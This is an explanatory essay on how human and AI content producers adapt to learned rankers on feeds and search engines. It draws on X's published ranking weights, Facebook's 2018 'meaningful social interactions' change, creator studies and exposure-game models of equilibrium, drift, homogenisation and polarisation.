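# Equilibria when AI agents produce content for AI-ranked feeds and search

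## Producers, rankers and equilibrium: the ideas the cases need

Software selects much of what people read and watch online. Recommender systems fill the feeds of services such as YouTube, TikTok and X. Search engines rank pages in response to a query, and newer AI search engines write an answer and cite a few pages. The writers, video makers and firms whose work passes through these systems are *producers*. They have long adjusted to whatever ranks well, and search engine optimisation, which means rewriting pages so that they rank higher, is an industry.

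With generative AI, the producer adjusting the content can itself be an AI model, called a *generative agent*. It writes or revises content towards a goal, often using figures on how its earlier content did. When such agents compete for places in a feed that another model orders, it is not obvious whether or where the competition settles. Content might drift from what its makers first intended, converge on one style, or grow more extreme. It might also divide into niches that suit people rather well. Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and the rest comes from how real rankers work.

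### How a learned ranker scores a post

A *ranker* decides which content each user sees and in what order. It can be a simple rule such as "newest first". A learned ranker orders content using a model that engineers train on records of who clicked, watched or replied to what. The model estimates what a given user would do with a given item. To compare users with items, it usually represents each one as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that lets a computer calculate how close a user is to an item.

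*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies a common family of rankers that score an item by the inner product of the user's list and the item's list, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the lists had two entries, one for sport and one for chess. For a user at (0.8, 0.6), a pure sport video at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a pure chess video at (0, 1) scores 0.6. A mixed video at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.98, so a producer trying to reach this user would combine the two. Real embeddings are much longer, and their entries are learned in training and have no labels such as "sport" or "chess".

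X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example, because the company has published code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023. In August 2026 it added the weights that its current system uses, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot carried. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through that code, describes how the system handles a single request. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a model called Phoenix uses embeddings of the user and the posts to retrieve promising ones from other accounts. Phoenix then makes about sixty separate predictions for each candidate, including the chance that this user will like it, reply, copy the link, mute the author or report the post, and how many seconds the user will spend on it. After scoring, the system keeps 50 posts and shows the user 35.

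A weighted sum turns the predictions into one score. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement and each w is the weight X attaches to it. X kept this form when it replaced the prediction model in January 2026. Some of the weights from August 2026 give the flavour:

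| Predicted action | Weight | Effect on the score of a 1% predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | +0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | +0.05 |
| Copy the link | 20 | +0.2 |
| Report | −234 | −2.34 |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular viewer will take each action. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post already has, so the widespread claim that one report cancels 468 likes is a misreading. Rare actions also need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score.

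The weights matter to producers because changing them can reverse the ranking of two posts that have stayed the same. Say the model gives post A a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. In 2023, when a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, A scored 0.235 and B scored 0.29. After the company changed the reply weight to 5, A scored 0.15 and B 0.12, so the post more likely to be liked ranked above the one more likely to start a conversation. Weights like these are a *lever*, meaning a choice open to whoever runs the ranker that changes what producers find worth making.

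The sum also lets enough predicted likes make up for missing replies, whatever the weights. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. They argue that it favours posts linking to low-credibility sources, which draw more of their engagement from one-click reactions. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for low-credibility tweets and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. In their simulation, changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure, but holding posts back until they had enough predicted replies and quotes closed much of it. The simulation used a rebuilt copy of the 2023 algorithm, so it is evidence about the scoring rule and only indirectly about X today.

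The ranker then adjusts the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. A last step gives up some score for variety by holding back posts too similar to others already chosen. So the ranker's objective, the quantity it maximises, is predicted engagement with several hand-set corrections.

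Published code shows producers only part of how a feed ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found 13 points where the live system depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had left out of its 2025 release. The parts that decide filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect. Publishing the weights filled some of that gap, but a producer who knows how much a predicted reply counts must still find out by trial which posts the model expects to draw replies. Platforms also adjust the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the 2023 release. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, a user's running commentary on the code, lists five successive values for the weight on "not interested" between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72.

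### Attention as a fixed pool

X's model scores each post without regard to the other candidates, but posts compete for only 35 places, so what a producer gains from a score depends on how the other posts score. Hron and colleagues build this competition into their definition of *exposure*. For each user, the ranker shows producer i's item with some probability, and the probabilities across all producers add up to one. Producer i's exposure is the average of its probability over all users, so one producer can gain exposure only if others lose it. How widely the ranker spreads each user's attention depends on a setting called the temperature; at zero, the top-scoring item gets all of it.

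The fixed pool is a simplification, since a better feed may keep people on the platform longer and some visitors arrive by outside links that no ranker controls. Hron and colleagues defend the simplification as reasonable for feeds that people scroll in the order given, and for search engines, where most users stay on the first page.

With a fixed pool, the value of any piece of content depends on what everyone else makes. A producer's *best response* is the content that earns it the most exposure given what the others are currently making. A *better response* is any change that improves on its present position, a weaker idea that suits producers who feel their way by trial and error. If every producer is already playing a best response, nobody can gain by changing alone, and that state is a *Nash equilibrium*. In symbols, for every producer i and every alternative x′ it could make,

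uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x′, x₋ᵢ)

where u is exposure and x₋ᵢ is what all the others make. The equilibrium is *pure* if each producer makes one fixed choice and *mixed* if producers randomise among several. One can also read a mixed strategy as a producer splitting its time across several kinds of item in fixed proportions.

The definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good outcome for users, as a small example shows. A feed has 100 users, of whom 60 prefer sport and 40 prefer chess. Each producer makes one kind of video. The feed shows users their preferred topic if anyone makes it and the other topic if not, so chess fans get sport when nobody makes chess videos. It splits users evenly among producers of the same topic.

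With two producers, both make sport and each gets 50 users. Neither switches to chess, because that would get it only 40. Sport is the best response whatever the other producer does, since against a chess producer, sport gets 60 users and chess gets 50. The 40 chess fans watch sport indefinitely, even though neither producer has made a mistake.

A third producer changes this. If all three made sport, each would get 33⅓, and any one of them could get 40 by moving to chess. After that move, the shares are 30, 30 and 40. A second sport producer who moved to chess would split the 40 and get 20, and the chess producer would get 33⅓ by returning to sport, so no producer gains by moving. Every user now has their preferred topic.

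The same comparison gives the general rule for two topics. When all n producers make the popular topic, each gets 1/n of the users, while a producer who switches to the niche alone gets all of the niche's users. Somebody therefore serves the niche when its share of users exceeds 1/n, which is a third with three producers and a twentieth with twenty. Well past that point, producers divide roughly in proportion to demand. If 60 of 100 users want the popular topic and 40 want the niche, ten producers would split six to four and get ten users each.

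The rule also depends on the feed always showing something. If it showed chess fans nothing until somebody made chess content, two sport producers would get 30 each and either could get 40 by switching to chess, so two producers would be enough to fill the niche. The platform would gain variety, but chess fans would have empty feeds until a producer switched.

Some games have no pure equilibrium. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, built one with two producers, three topics and three users whose tastes make each topic beat one rival and lose to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. The producer who is behind can always get ahead by switching topics. From this they proved that no ranker can always show the user something, favour the best match while meeting a few basic fairness conditions, and guarantee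 a stable outcome in every game. Their Shapley mediator restores stability by sometimes showing the user nothing, which it does more often when the best available match is worse.

The circular game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each producer picks each topic a third of the time. Hron and colleagues proved that their exposure games always have at least one mixed equilibrium but may have no pure one. A mixed equilibrium gives little reassurance that a real platform would settle, since the content would keep changing at random even though the odds stay fixed.

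### Four outcomes and how to measure them

*Content drift* is the movement of a producer's content away from what the producer would have made without ranking pressure. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the distance between the embeddings of a publisher's current and original documents. The paper subtracts a penalty for that distance from the publisher's payoff, because a document that has moved conveys less of what its author intended. The original is given in a model, but on a real platform nobody sees what a producer would have made without the ranker, so researchers have to compare current work with earlier work, which may already have been shaped by an earlier ranker.

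*Homogenisation* is growing similarity among items made by different producers. Researchers usually measure it by embedding the items, averaging the similarity over all pairs from different producers, and repeating this at a later date. The result depends on the embedding. An embedding that mostly captures subject matter will miss producers converging in tone, and a narrower mix of topics can be mistaken for convergence in style.

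*Specialisation* means that different producers serve different tastes. One can measure it by the number of topics that have at least one producer, or by the share of users who can find something close to what they want. In the sport and chess feed, that share is 60% with two producers and 100% with three. A feed can have specialisation between topics and homogenisation within them. For example, it may carry both sport and chess while all the sport videos look alike.

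*Polarisation* is the movement of content or users towards opposed extremes. Researchers place items or people on a scale, such as political position, and check whether they spread towards the two ends. A related measure, amplification, compares how much of a given kind of content the ranked and chronological feeds deliver. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports such a comparison from 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. The ranked feed amplified toxic content by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts, with no significant effect for right-leaning ones. This finding concerns selection and does not show whether producers then write more toxic posts, which would make it an equilibrium effect.

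A ranker can shift users' opinions without polarising them. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises research on nearly 5,000 X users. Turning on the "For You" feed shifted opinions towards more conservative views, and the shift persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. This would be polarisation only if other users moved the opposite way.

### What a generative agent changes

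The sport and chess producers could be people or programs. Generative agents change the game by affecting how much content costs to produce, how quickly producers can revise it, and how likely it is that many of them run the same model.

A person with time for one video has to choose between sport and chess, while an agent that produces content for almost nothing can supply both. Cheaper production also brings in more producers, which lowers the 1/n threshold. With a thousand producers, a niche needs only slightly more than 0.1% of users to be served. By this reasoning, cheap content should serve minority tastes better, provided that the new producers differ from one another.

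Equilibrium doesn't describe how producers reach a stable outcome, so the speed at which they adapt matters too. Hron and colleagues note that creators often adapt only some time after a platform changes its ranker, which makes the effect hard to detect in an ordinary trial. An agent that revises after every round of feedback shortens the delay. Producers may then reach a stable outcome sooner if one exists; otherwise they cycle through strategies faster. Rankers change too. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, and the company says predicted replies to such posts no longer count towards their ranking. Mick reads each release of the code with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so AI already helps some producers keep up with the ranker.

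The definition of Nash equilibrium assumes that a producer changes its content alone, and shared models undermine that assumption. Suppose three agents run the same model on the same feedback, and all begin with sport. Each works out that switching to chess would earn it 40 instead of 33⅓, so all three switch. Each then earns 33⅓ from chess and sees that a lone sport producer would earn 60, so all three switch back. Two agents on sport and one on chess would be an equilibrium, but identical agents that always switch together never reach it.

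Randomising breaks the deadlock but often leaves the chess fans with no chess. If the three agents must all use the same odds, the only mixed equilibrium has each making sport 80% of the time, so all three choose sport in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of rounds. Three producers who could settle into different roles would serve the chess fans every time. Experiments are needed to show how closely real language models resemble one another as authors, and their instructions, histories and access to data may well differ enough to make them choose differently.

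## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and how human creators adapted

In January 2018 Facebook changed how its News Feed ranked posts, and by the following year publishers and political parties were telling the company that they had changed their posts to match. Outsiders know this largely because Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the US authorities in 2021. On how creators adapted, the documents mostly contain what publishers and parties said about themselves. Outside analysts have measured some of what was posted, and their results only partly agree with these accounts.

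### The point system

By late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Rachel Metz reported for CNN Business that in December the company planned to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying that people would interact more with friends and family but watch less professionally made video and probably spend less time on the site. Using internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) showed in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement.

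MSI gave each interaction points, with a like worth one. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Hagey and Horwitz published the early values, and Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced how Facebook revised some of them.

| Interaction | Early points | Later points |
|---|---|---|
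| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4 in 2018, 1.5 in 2020; from September 2020, 0 for "angry" and 2 for "love" and "sad" |
| Reshare without text | 5 | no change reported |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 | no change reported |
| One-character comment | 15 | 0 |

As on X, the ranker applied its weights to the predicted chance of each interaction, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). A heavy weight on comments boosts posts that start quarrels as well as posts that start conversations. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had been classed as significant, the comments alone would have counted as much as 480,000 likes.

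Facebook also gave a post extra credit if its system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it, a component that staff called "downstream MSI". Scores had no ceiling. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, so a post like that stayed at the top of the feed even when Facebook halved its score because it looked harmful.

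The company corrected parts of this over the next three years. Its data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. After Facebook cut the weight on anger to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site held steady. The small number of angry reactions helps explain the steady activity. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week and 63 billion likes, so even at four points each, angry reactions carried less than 3% of the weight that likes did. Facebook was more reluctant to drop downstream MSI. It did so for civic and health posts in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced MSI.

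These internal results concern which posts the feed selected. They don't show whether anybody wrote differently once the weights changed.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

The evidence on that question in the documents is mostly testimony. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official that the most divisive content was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He said junk science, disturbing news and gross images also did well, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled.

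Peretti was drawing on BuzzFeed's own figures and on his impression of how other publishers' posts performed. BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook traffic, so it had an interest in undoing the change. Comscore, a data firm, found that BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, while ABC News lost 12% and Breitbart 46%. Publishers were therefore competing for less traffic while Facebook was changing how it ranked posts, and either the lost traffic or the new ranking could have pushed them towards provocation.

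An internal Facebook report from April 2019 recorded political parties' accounts of how they had adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed this to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and that they tried not to use them, but "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had also changed their policy positions, which would be polarisation in a stricter sense than a change of tone, but Hagey and Horwitz do not name the parties or say in which direction they moved.

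A party that has turned nasty has good reason to blame the platform, and the 80% figure is an estimate by the people who wrote the posts. But they were admitting to something unflattering, and they described their motive, which a count of posts can't show. Facebook's public reply addressed a larger claim than the parties had made. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No."

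### What outside data show

The Washington Post asked Sotrender, a Polish social media analytics firm, to check the Polish parties' account against public data. After 2018, negative posts by the major parties became more likely to receive large numbers of shares, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. That fits the parties' claim that the ranking change rewarded negative posts. The data gave less support to their claim that they became more negative in response. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before the ranking change. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, the firm looked only at official pages, and much of the fighting took place elsewhere, so a party could have kept its own page polite and left the attacks to others.

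A ranking rule can also fill a feed with anger by rewarding newcomers who already fit it, even if established producers change nothing. The far-right Confederation party, formed in late 2018, didn't need to change its style to suit the ranker. It told the Post that it was "good with emotional messages", and by 2021 it had more Facebook followers than any other Polish party despite holding just 11 seats in parliament.

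Kevin Reuning and colleagues studied local party pages in the United States and concluded that the change may have doubled total shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes Reuning's caveat that nobody can say what caused the shift without seeing the algorithm. Shares also measure how the audience responded, not whether Republican pages wrote their posts differently.

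Comparison groups can help isolate the effect of a ranking change. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares user reactions to news posts with reactions to posts by restaurant chains, shops, sports leagues and streaming services, which Facebook's later moves against news should not have affected. If reactions to both groups had fallen together, the cause would probably have been something general, such as people leaving the site. The paper uses this method, called difference-in-differences, to measure the visibility of news, not how newsrooms responded.

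Callum Shaw similarly uses the 2018 update to study users, treating it as a sudden outside increase in homophily, people's tendency to connect with others like themselves. He finds that such an increase can itself cause tribalism or make it worse. This is evidence of polarisation, but the effect comes from whom people meet in the feed and doesn't require publishers to change what they make.

### Studies of what people choose to post

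To show that rewards change content, a study has to follow the same producers over time or assign the rewards itself. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) did both in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, following 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets and running two experiments with 240 participants in total. People who received likes and shares for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again, as theories of learning by reward predict. According to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, people with politically moderate networks were especially sensitive to this feedback.

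That supports the mechanism Peretti and the Spanish parties described. Producers can drift towards outrage by repeating what worked, without anyone planning a strategy. The same evidence is weaker support for polarisation, because a person can grow angrier without changing their position.

Competing for attention can also make content less informative without making it angrier. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 freelance writers to summarise scientific research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate for the general public. She randomly assigned each writer to inform readers accurately, get them to click for more, or write something they would expect others to share, with a possible $5 bonus. She could directly measure how far each of the 595 summaries drifted from the research materials its writer had received.

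Writers aiming for clicks or shares conveyed less accurate information, said less about methods and used more than twice as many exclamation and question marks. They filled the space with appeals to the reader, such as a promise of better sleep, but didn't make more false statements about the findings. Readers who saw only these summaries scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on knowledge questions. However, 24 to 25% of readers clicked through, compared with 20% otherwise, and those who did learned more, which made up for much of the loss. When Serra-Garcia had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, write 360 summaries under different objectives, the results were qualitatively similar.

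Both attention goals led writers towards the same devices, which hints that styles were converging, though a direct test would have to measure how similar different writers' summaries became. The writers also worked for a one-off bonus and never saw how their earlier summaries had done, so the experiment captures their first guess about what attracts attention, whereas producers on a real platform can keep adjusting.

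Advertising has pushed some creators the other way. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2024) studied over 15,000 German YouTubers and more than a million videos. YouTube allowed one ad break in videos shorter than ten minutes and any number in longer ones, but many creators didn't know this until a new YouTube tool made the rule obvious in November 2015. Creators whose videos already ran close to ten minutes could most easily make them long enough, so Kerkhof used that closeness to predict who would gain ad breaks, and compared changes in their content with changes in the content of creators whose options stayed the same.

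Creators who could add ad breaks became about 20 percentage points less likely to make mainstream videos, a drop of about half from the starting rate. Mainstream videos are those tagged with the keywords that drew the most views in their category. Kerkhof's explanation is that a viewer annoyed by an extra ad can go elsewhere if many channels offer the same thing, so a creator who wants to show more ads is safer in a niche. In the 2021 working-paper version, viewers' comments fit this explanation, because a given number of comments began to come from fewer people. The estimate depends heavily on the closeness measure. For the keywords most creators were using, the estimated fall was also about 20 points, but a plain comparison without the measure found an effect near zero.

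German YouTube creators as a whole used 2.10 million distinct keywords in the fifteen months after the change, up from 1.09 million in the fifteen months before. Yet videos were spread slightly more unevenly over keywords. The Gini coefficient, where zero means perfectly even, rose from 0.848 to 0.862. Kerkhof suggests that newcomers copying popular channels may explain why uploads as a whole grew no less concentrated even though some creators moved away from what most others were making.

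Sun and Zhu's earlier study of a Chinese blogging platform found the reverse. When the platform began sharing advertising revenue, bloggers moved towards popular topics. Kerkhof reconciles the two results by noting that the ads on the blogs were unobtrusive, so they didn't drive readers away and a bigger audience meant more money. If this is right, whether ad revenue leads creators to copy each other or seek out niches depends on how much the ads annoy people, which is unrelated to ranking.

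### Feedback as a lever

Likes and comments also affect how much people post. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) analysed two billion Reddit posts and found that users whose posts went viral, defined as reaching the 80th percentile of attention, produced 183% more posts a day over the next month than users whose posts hadn't. In a smaller sample of nine thousand TikTok creators, the figure was 190%. The Reddit result better isolates the effect of attention, because Reddit's users are mostly anonymous and it pays them nothing, while TikTok creators may hope for money or fame.

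The first 20 upvotes had most of the effect, and the next 200 added little. Srinivasan then ran an experiment in which about a thousand bot accounts posted comments written by an OpenAI model on other users' posts. Adding three comments raised the number of posts people made over the next week by 15%. Six comments had no effect on average, partly because Reddit users downvoted them more and accused their authors of being bots more often, which suggests that people want attention that looks real.

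If early attention matters most, a platform can get more posts by moving some of it from people who have plenty to people who have little. LinkedIn built this into its feed. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, all of them LinkedIn employees, scored each item k by creator i for a viewer j as

score = α × (expected value to the viewer) + (1 − α) × (chance that j reacts) × Cᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the value to the creator of one more reaction, and α sets how much the feed favours viewers over creators. An early version used a rule of thumb in which Cᵢ shrank as the creator's expected feedback grew. The newer version estimated Cᵢ from data. The team trained a model on a month of activity, sampled from 100 million active members, to predict whether each person would post in the following week. They then calculated how much the prediction would rise if that person received a little more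 feedback. If two posts are equally interesting to a viewer, but one more reaction would raise the chance of another post by 0.1 percentage points for a busy creator and by 2 points for an occasional one, the creator part of the score is twenty times larger for the occasional creator, whose post ranks higher. People who visited LinkedIn about once a month were far more sensitive to feedback than those who came daily.

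The rule of thumb raised the number of creators who kept posting from week to week by 5.26%, compared with a feed that ignored creators' interests. Replacing it with the model raised the number of people who contributed publicly and got a response by a further 4.9%, and reshares by 12.04%. The number of retained creators rose by a further 3.5%, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.19). Several of the other results were only just statistically significant, and the team looked at many metrics, so the effect sizes should be read with some caution. Viewers' engagement stayed about the same or rose very slightly.

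A platform can therefore change how much people produce by using its ranker to redirect reactions, without paying anyone or announcing a new rule. LinkedIn measured participation, so it is unclear whether the extra posts were more varied than the ones they displaced. Drawing in occasional contributors should increase variety if they write about different things.

### Why tests on users miss producers

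Platforms normally judge a ranking change with an A/B test, which shows the new feed to a random group of users and compares them with users still on the old one. Facebook's tests of MSI in August 2018 found that users spent less time on the site, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily active people mostly improved. Whatever their exact design, tests that compare groups of users are poorly suited to detecting what the Polish party said it had done.

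Suppose a new ranker doubles the reach of negative posts and a platform tests it on 1% of users. A party that posts something negative gains about 1% in total reach, too little to notice, so the test doesn't change what the party posts. When the platform launches the ranker for everyone, the gain becomes 100% and the party rewrites its posts. In a larger test, the party might turn negative, but its posts would appear in the feeds of users with and without the new ranker, so comparing the two groups would miss much of the change.

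Randomising producers instead can mislead because they compete for a fixed pool of attention. Suppose ten producers each reach 10 of 100 users. If a boost lifts five of them to 12, the other five drop to 8, and the measured advantage is 50%. If all ten get the boost, each still reaches 10. Statisticians describe both problems as violations of the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that one participant's treatment not affect the others' outcomes.

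Tu and colleagues worked around this using what LinkedIn calls ego clusters. They randomly assigned a sample of members, the "egos", to treatment or control. They then changed the feeds of each treated ego's connections but not the ego's own, so that the ego received roughly the feedback it would get if the whole network had switched. This design has less statistical power because each cluster uses many people to produce one observation. Clusters also overlap, which dilutes the measured effect. And since most of an ego's rivals still get their feedback under the old rules, the test cannot show what happens once they all start posting more too.

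The other obstacle is that producers take time to adapt. Peretti wrote to Facebook months after the change, and the report on European parties came more than a year after it. In Kerkhof's data, the move away from mainstream videos kept growing over the fifteen months after the new ad tool arrived, so a trial of a few weeks would have caught only the start. Hron and colleagues propose calculating, before launch, what content a ranker would reward once all producers had adapted to it.

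## How widely a ranker spreads attention

Calculating what a ranker will reward requires a model of how producers respond to it. Hron and colleagues use an exposure game, in which the ranker and the users stay fixed and only the producers act. Each of n producers chooses one point s in the embedding space as its item. Every item must have length one, because a producer could otherwise raise its scores by scaling up its item's coordinates. If pure sport is at (1, 0) and pure chess is at (0, 1), an even mix is therefore at (0.71, 0.71).

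The ranker shows producer i's item to a user with embedding c with probability

pᵢ(c) = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/τ) / [exp(⟨c, s₁⟩/τ) + … + exp(⟨c, sₙ⟩/τ)]

This formula is the softmax, where ⟨c, s⟩ is the inner-product score and τ is the temperature. A producer tries to maximise its utility, which is its exposure.

Suppose a user at (1, 0) cares only about sport and there are two videos. The pure sport video scores 1, and the mostly sport video, at (0.83, 0.55), scores 0.83. The pure sport video gets 54% of this user's attention at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.1, and practically all of it at 0.01. On a real platform, the temperature stands for several things, including any exploration (showing some items at random to learn what people like) and people's tendency to scroll past the top item.

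Above zero temperature, exposure changes smoothly as content changes, and the set of possible positions is closed and bounded, so a theorem Irving Glicksberg published in 1952 guarantees at least one mixed equilibrium. At zero temperature, a tiny edit can win or lose a user outright, so the proof relies on a different theorem.

Pure equilibria are harder to guarantee. The standard existence theorems require that a position between two others give a producer at least as much exposure as the worse of the two. In exposure games, an intermediate position can get less exposure than either.

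### Sixty sport fans and forty chess fans

Suppose 60% of users want only sport, represented by the point (1, 0), and 40% want only chess, represented by (0, 1). The average user is (0.6, 0.4), which has length √(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.72. Dividing by the length gives (0.83, 0.55). A video at that point is mostly about sport with a good deal of chess, and each group would prefer a video about only its own subject.

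At a high temperature, the best video to make is still the one aimed at the average user. The exponentials in the softmax are then nearly linear, so exposure rises almost in proportion to score, and an extra point of score adds about the same exposure with any user. A video's total score over all users is proportional to its score for the average user, which is highest when the video points in the average user's direction. Hron and colleagues proved more generally that for any gain, however small, there is a temperature above which no producer can gain more than that by leaving the position they all share.

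At a low temperature, only ranking first earns exposure. The table shows the exposure a producer gets by leaving the shared position while everyone else stays there. A producer who stays gets 50% of the exposure when there are two producers and 10% when there are ten.

| Temperature | Two producers, one moves to pure sport | Ten producers, one moves to pure sport | Ten producers, one moves to pure chess |
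|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 43.6% | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | 50.7% | 22.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.01 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

With two producers, a producer gains by moving only once the temperature falls to about 0.106. With ten, a producer already gains by moving at 0.3, because one who stays gets only 1/n of the attention, where n is the number of producers, as in the earlier sport and chess feed.

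In the two-producer game at 0.1, moving part of the way, to (0.97, 0.25), lowers exposure to 49.6%, although moving all the way raises it to 50.7%. A producer who makes small edits and keeps only those that raise exposure would therefore never leave the shared position. Hron and colleagues use the term "local Nash equilibrium" for a state in which no producer can gain by making a small change.

When no embedding has negative entries, only the shared position can be a pure equilibrium of the two-producer game. Below a temperature of 0.106 it stops being one, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If the temperature is 0.01 and A moves to pure sport, A takes 60% of the attention. B could then make a video at (0.999, 0.04). Sport fans like it almost as much as A's, so B gets 48% of them, along with nearly all the chess fans, for 68% in total. A can answer by tilting a little further towards chess.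 The two edge towards the middle until one gains by jumping back to pure sport, and the cycle repeats.

With more producers, low temperatures can support a pure equilibrium in which producers serve different groups. In Hron and colleagues' four-producer example, each producer is close to some users but shifted towards its nearest rival, which they call "protective positioning". Moving a sport video from (1, 0) to (0.995, 0.1) lowers its score with sport fans by half a per cent and raises its score with chess fans from 0 to 0.1. The shift also leaves a rival less room between the producer and its audience.

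Raising a ranker's temperature can therefore discourage niche content, even though engineers add exploration partly to give unfamiliar content a chance. If producers adapt, heavy exploration means that a chess video cannot rely on reaching chess fans, so making one is no longer worthwhile.

### Auditing a ranker before launch

Hron and colleagues propose a pre-deployment audit based on the same model. The auditor freezes the ranker, uses its embeddings of real users as the audience, lets simulated producers compete, and observes where they end up.

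Hron and colleagues tried this on film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and music listening data from 13,698 LastFM users. They trained rankers on each dataset and added 10 or 100 producers with one new item each. Every producer repeatedly moved its item in the direction that raised its exposure fastest, until the items stopped moving. At a temperature of 1, the producers gathered around the average user on both datasets, regardless of the number of producers or the length of the embeddings. At 0.1 and 0.01 they spread out, though small groups sometimes landed on the same point. The method may partly cause this clumping, because all the producers move at once and any two that meet get identical updates from then on.

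In the audit, the length of the ranker's embeddings also affected what producers made, separately from temperature. Men made up 71% of the MovieLens users, and rankers with 50-number embeddings pushed producers towards content for men more strongly than rankers with three-number embeddings. On LastFM, longer embeddings likewise favoured content resembling what male artists already made. Longer embeddings allow finer targeting, which producers use to target the majority more precisely.

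The search finds only local equilibria, so in the sport and chess game with two producers at 0.1, it would stop at the shared position and miss the profitable jump. Hron and colleagues also had no access to a live platform, so they could not check whether real creators would move as the simulated ones did.

### When users move too

What people watch can change what they like, and an audience that shifts in this way is a moving target. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let users and creators change one another through the ranker. Both are vectors of length one whose entries may be negative, so that a negative score means dislike. In each round:

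1. The ranker recommends one creator to each user, for example by softmax with a sensitivity β, which is one divided by the temperature.
2. Each user u who has seen creator v moves to u + η_u f(v, u) v, rescaled to length one.
3. Each creator v moves to v + η_c × (the average of g(u, v) u over its audience), rescaled to length one.

The two η values set how fast users and creators change. The functions f and g have the same sign as the score, so a user and a creator move closer together if the user likes the content and further apart otherwise. For example, if f equals the score of 0.8 and η_u is 0.1, a user at (0.8, 0.6) who watches a video by a sport creator at (1, 0) moves to (0.83, 0.56). A user at (−0.6, 0.8), who dislikes sport, moves to (−0.64, 0.77) after seeing the same video and dislikes sport slightly more.

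Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator has at least some fixed chance of reaching every user, and neither side changes too fast, the system almost always ends in one of two states. Either all users and creators gather around a single point, or they split into two groups at exactly opposite points. This holds for any number of topics in the embedding. From almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to one of these states, and because each such sequence has a nonzero chance of occurring, one must eventually occur.

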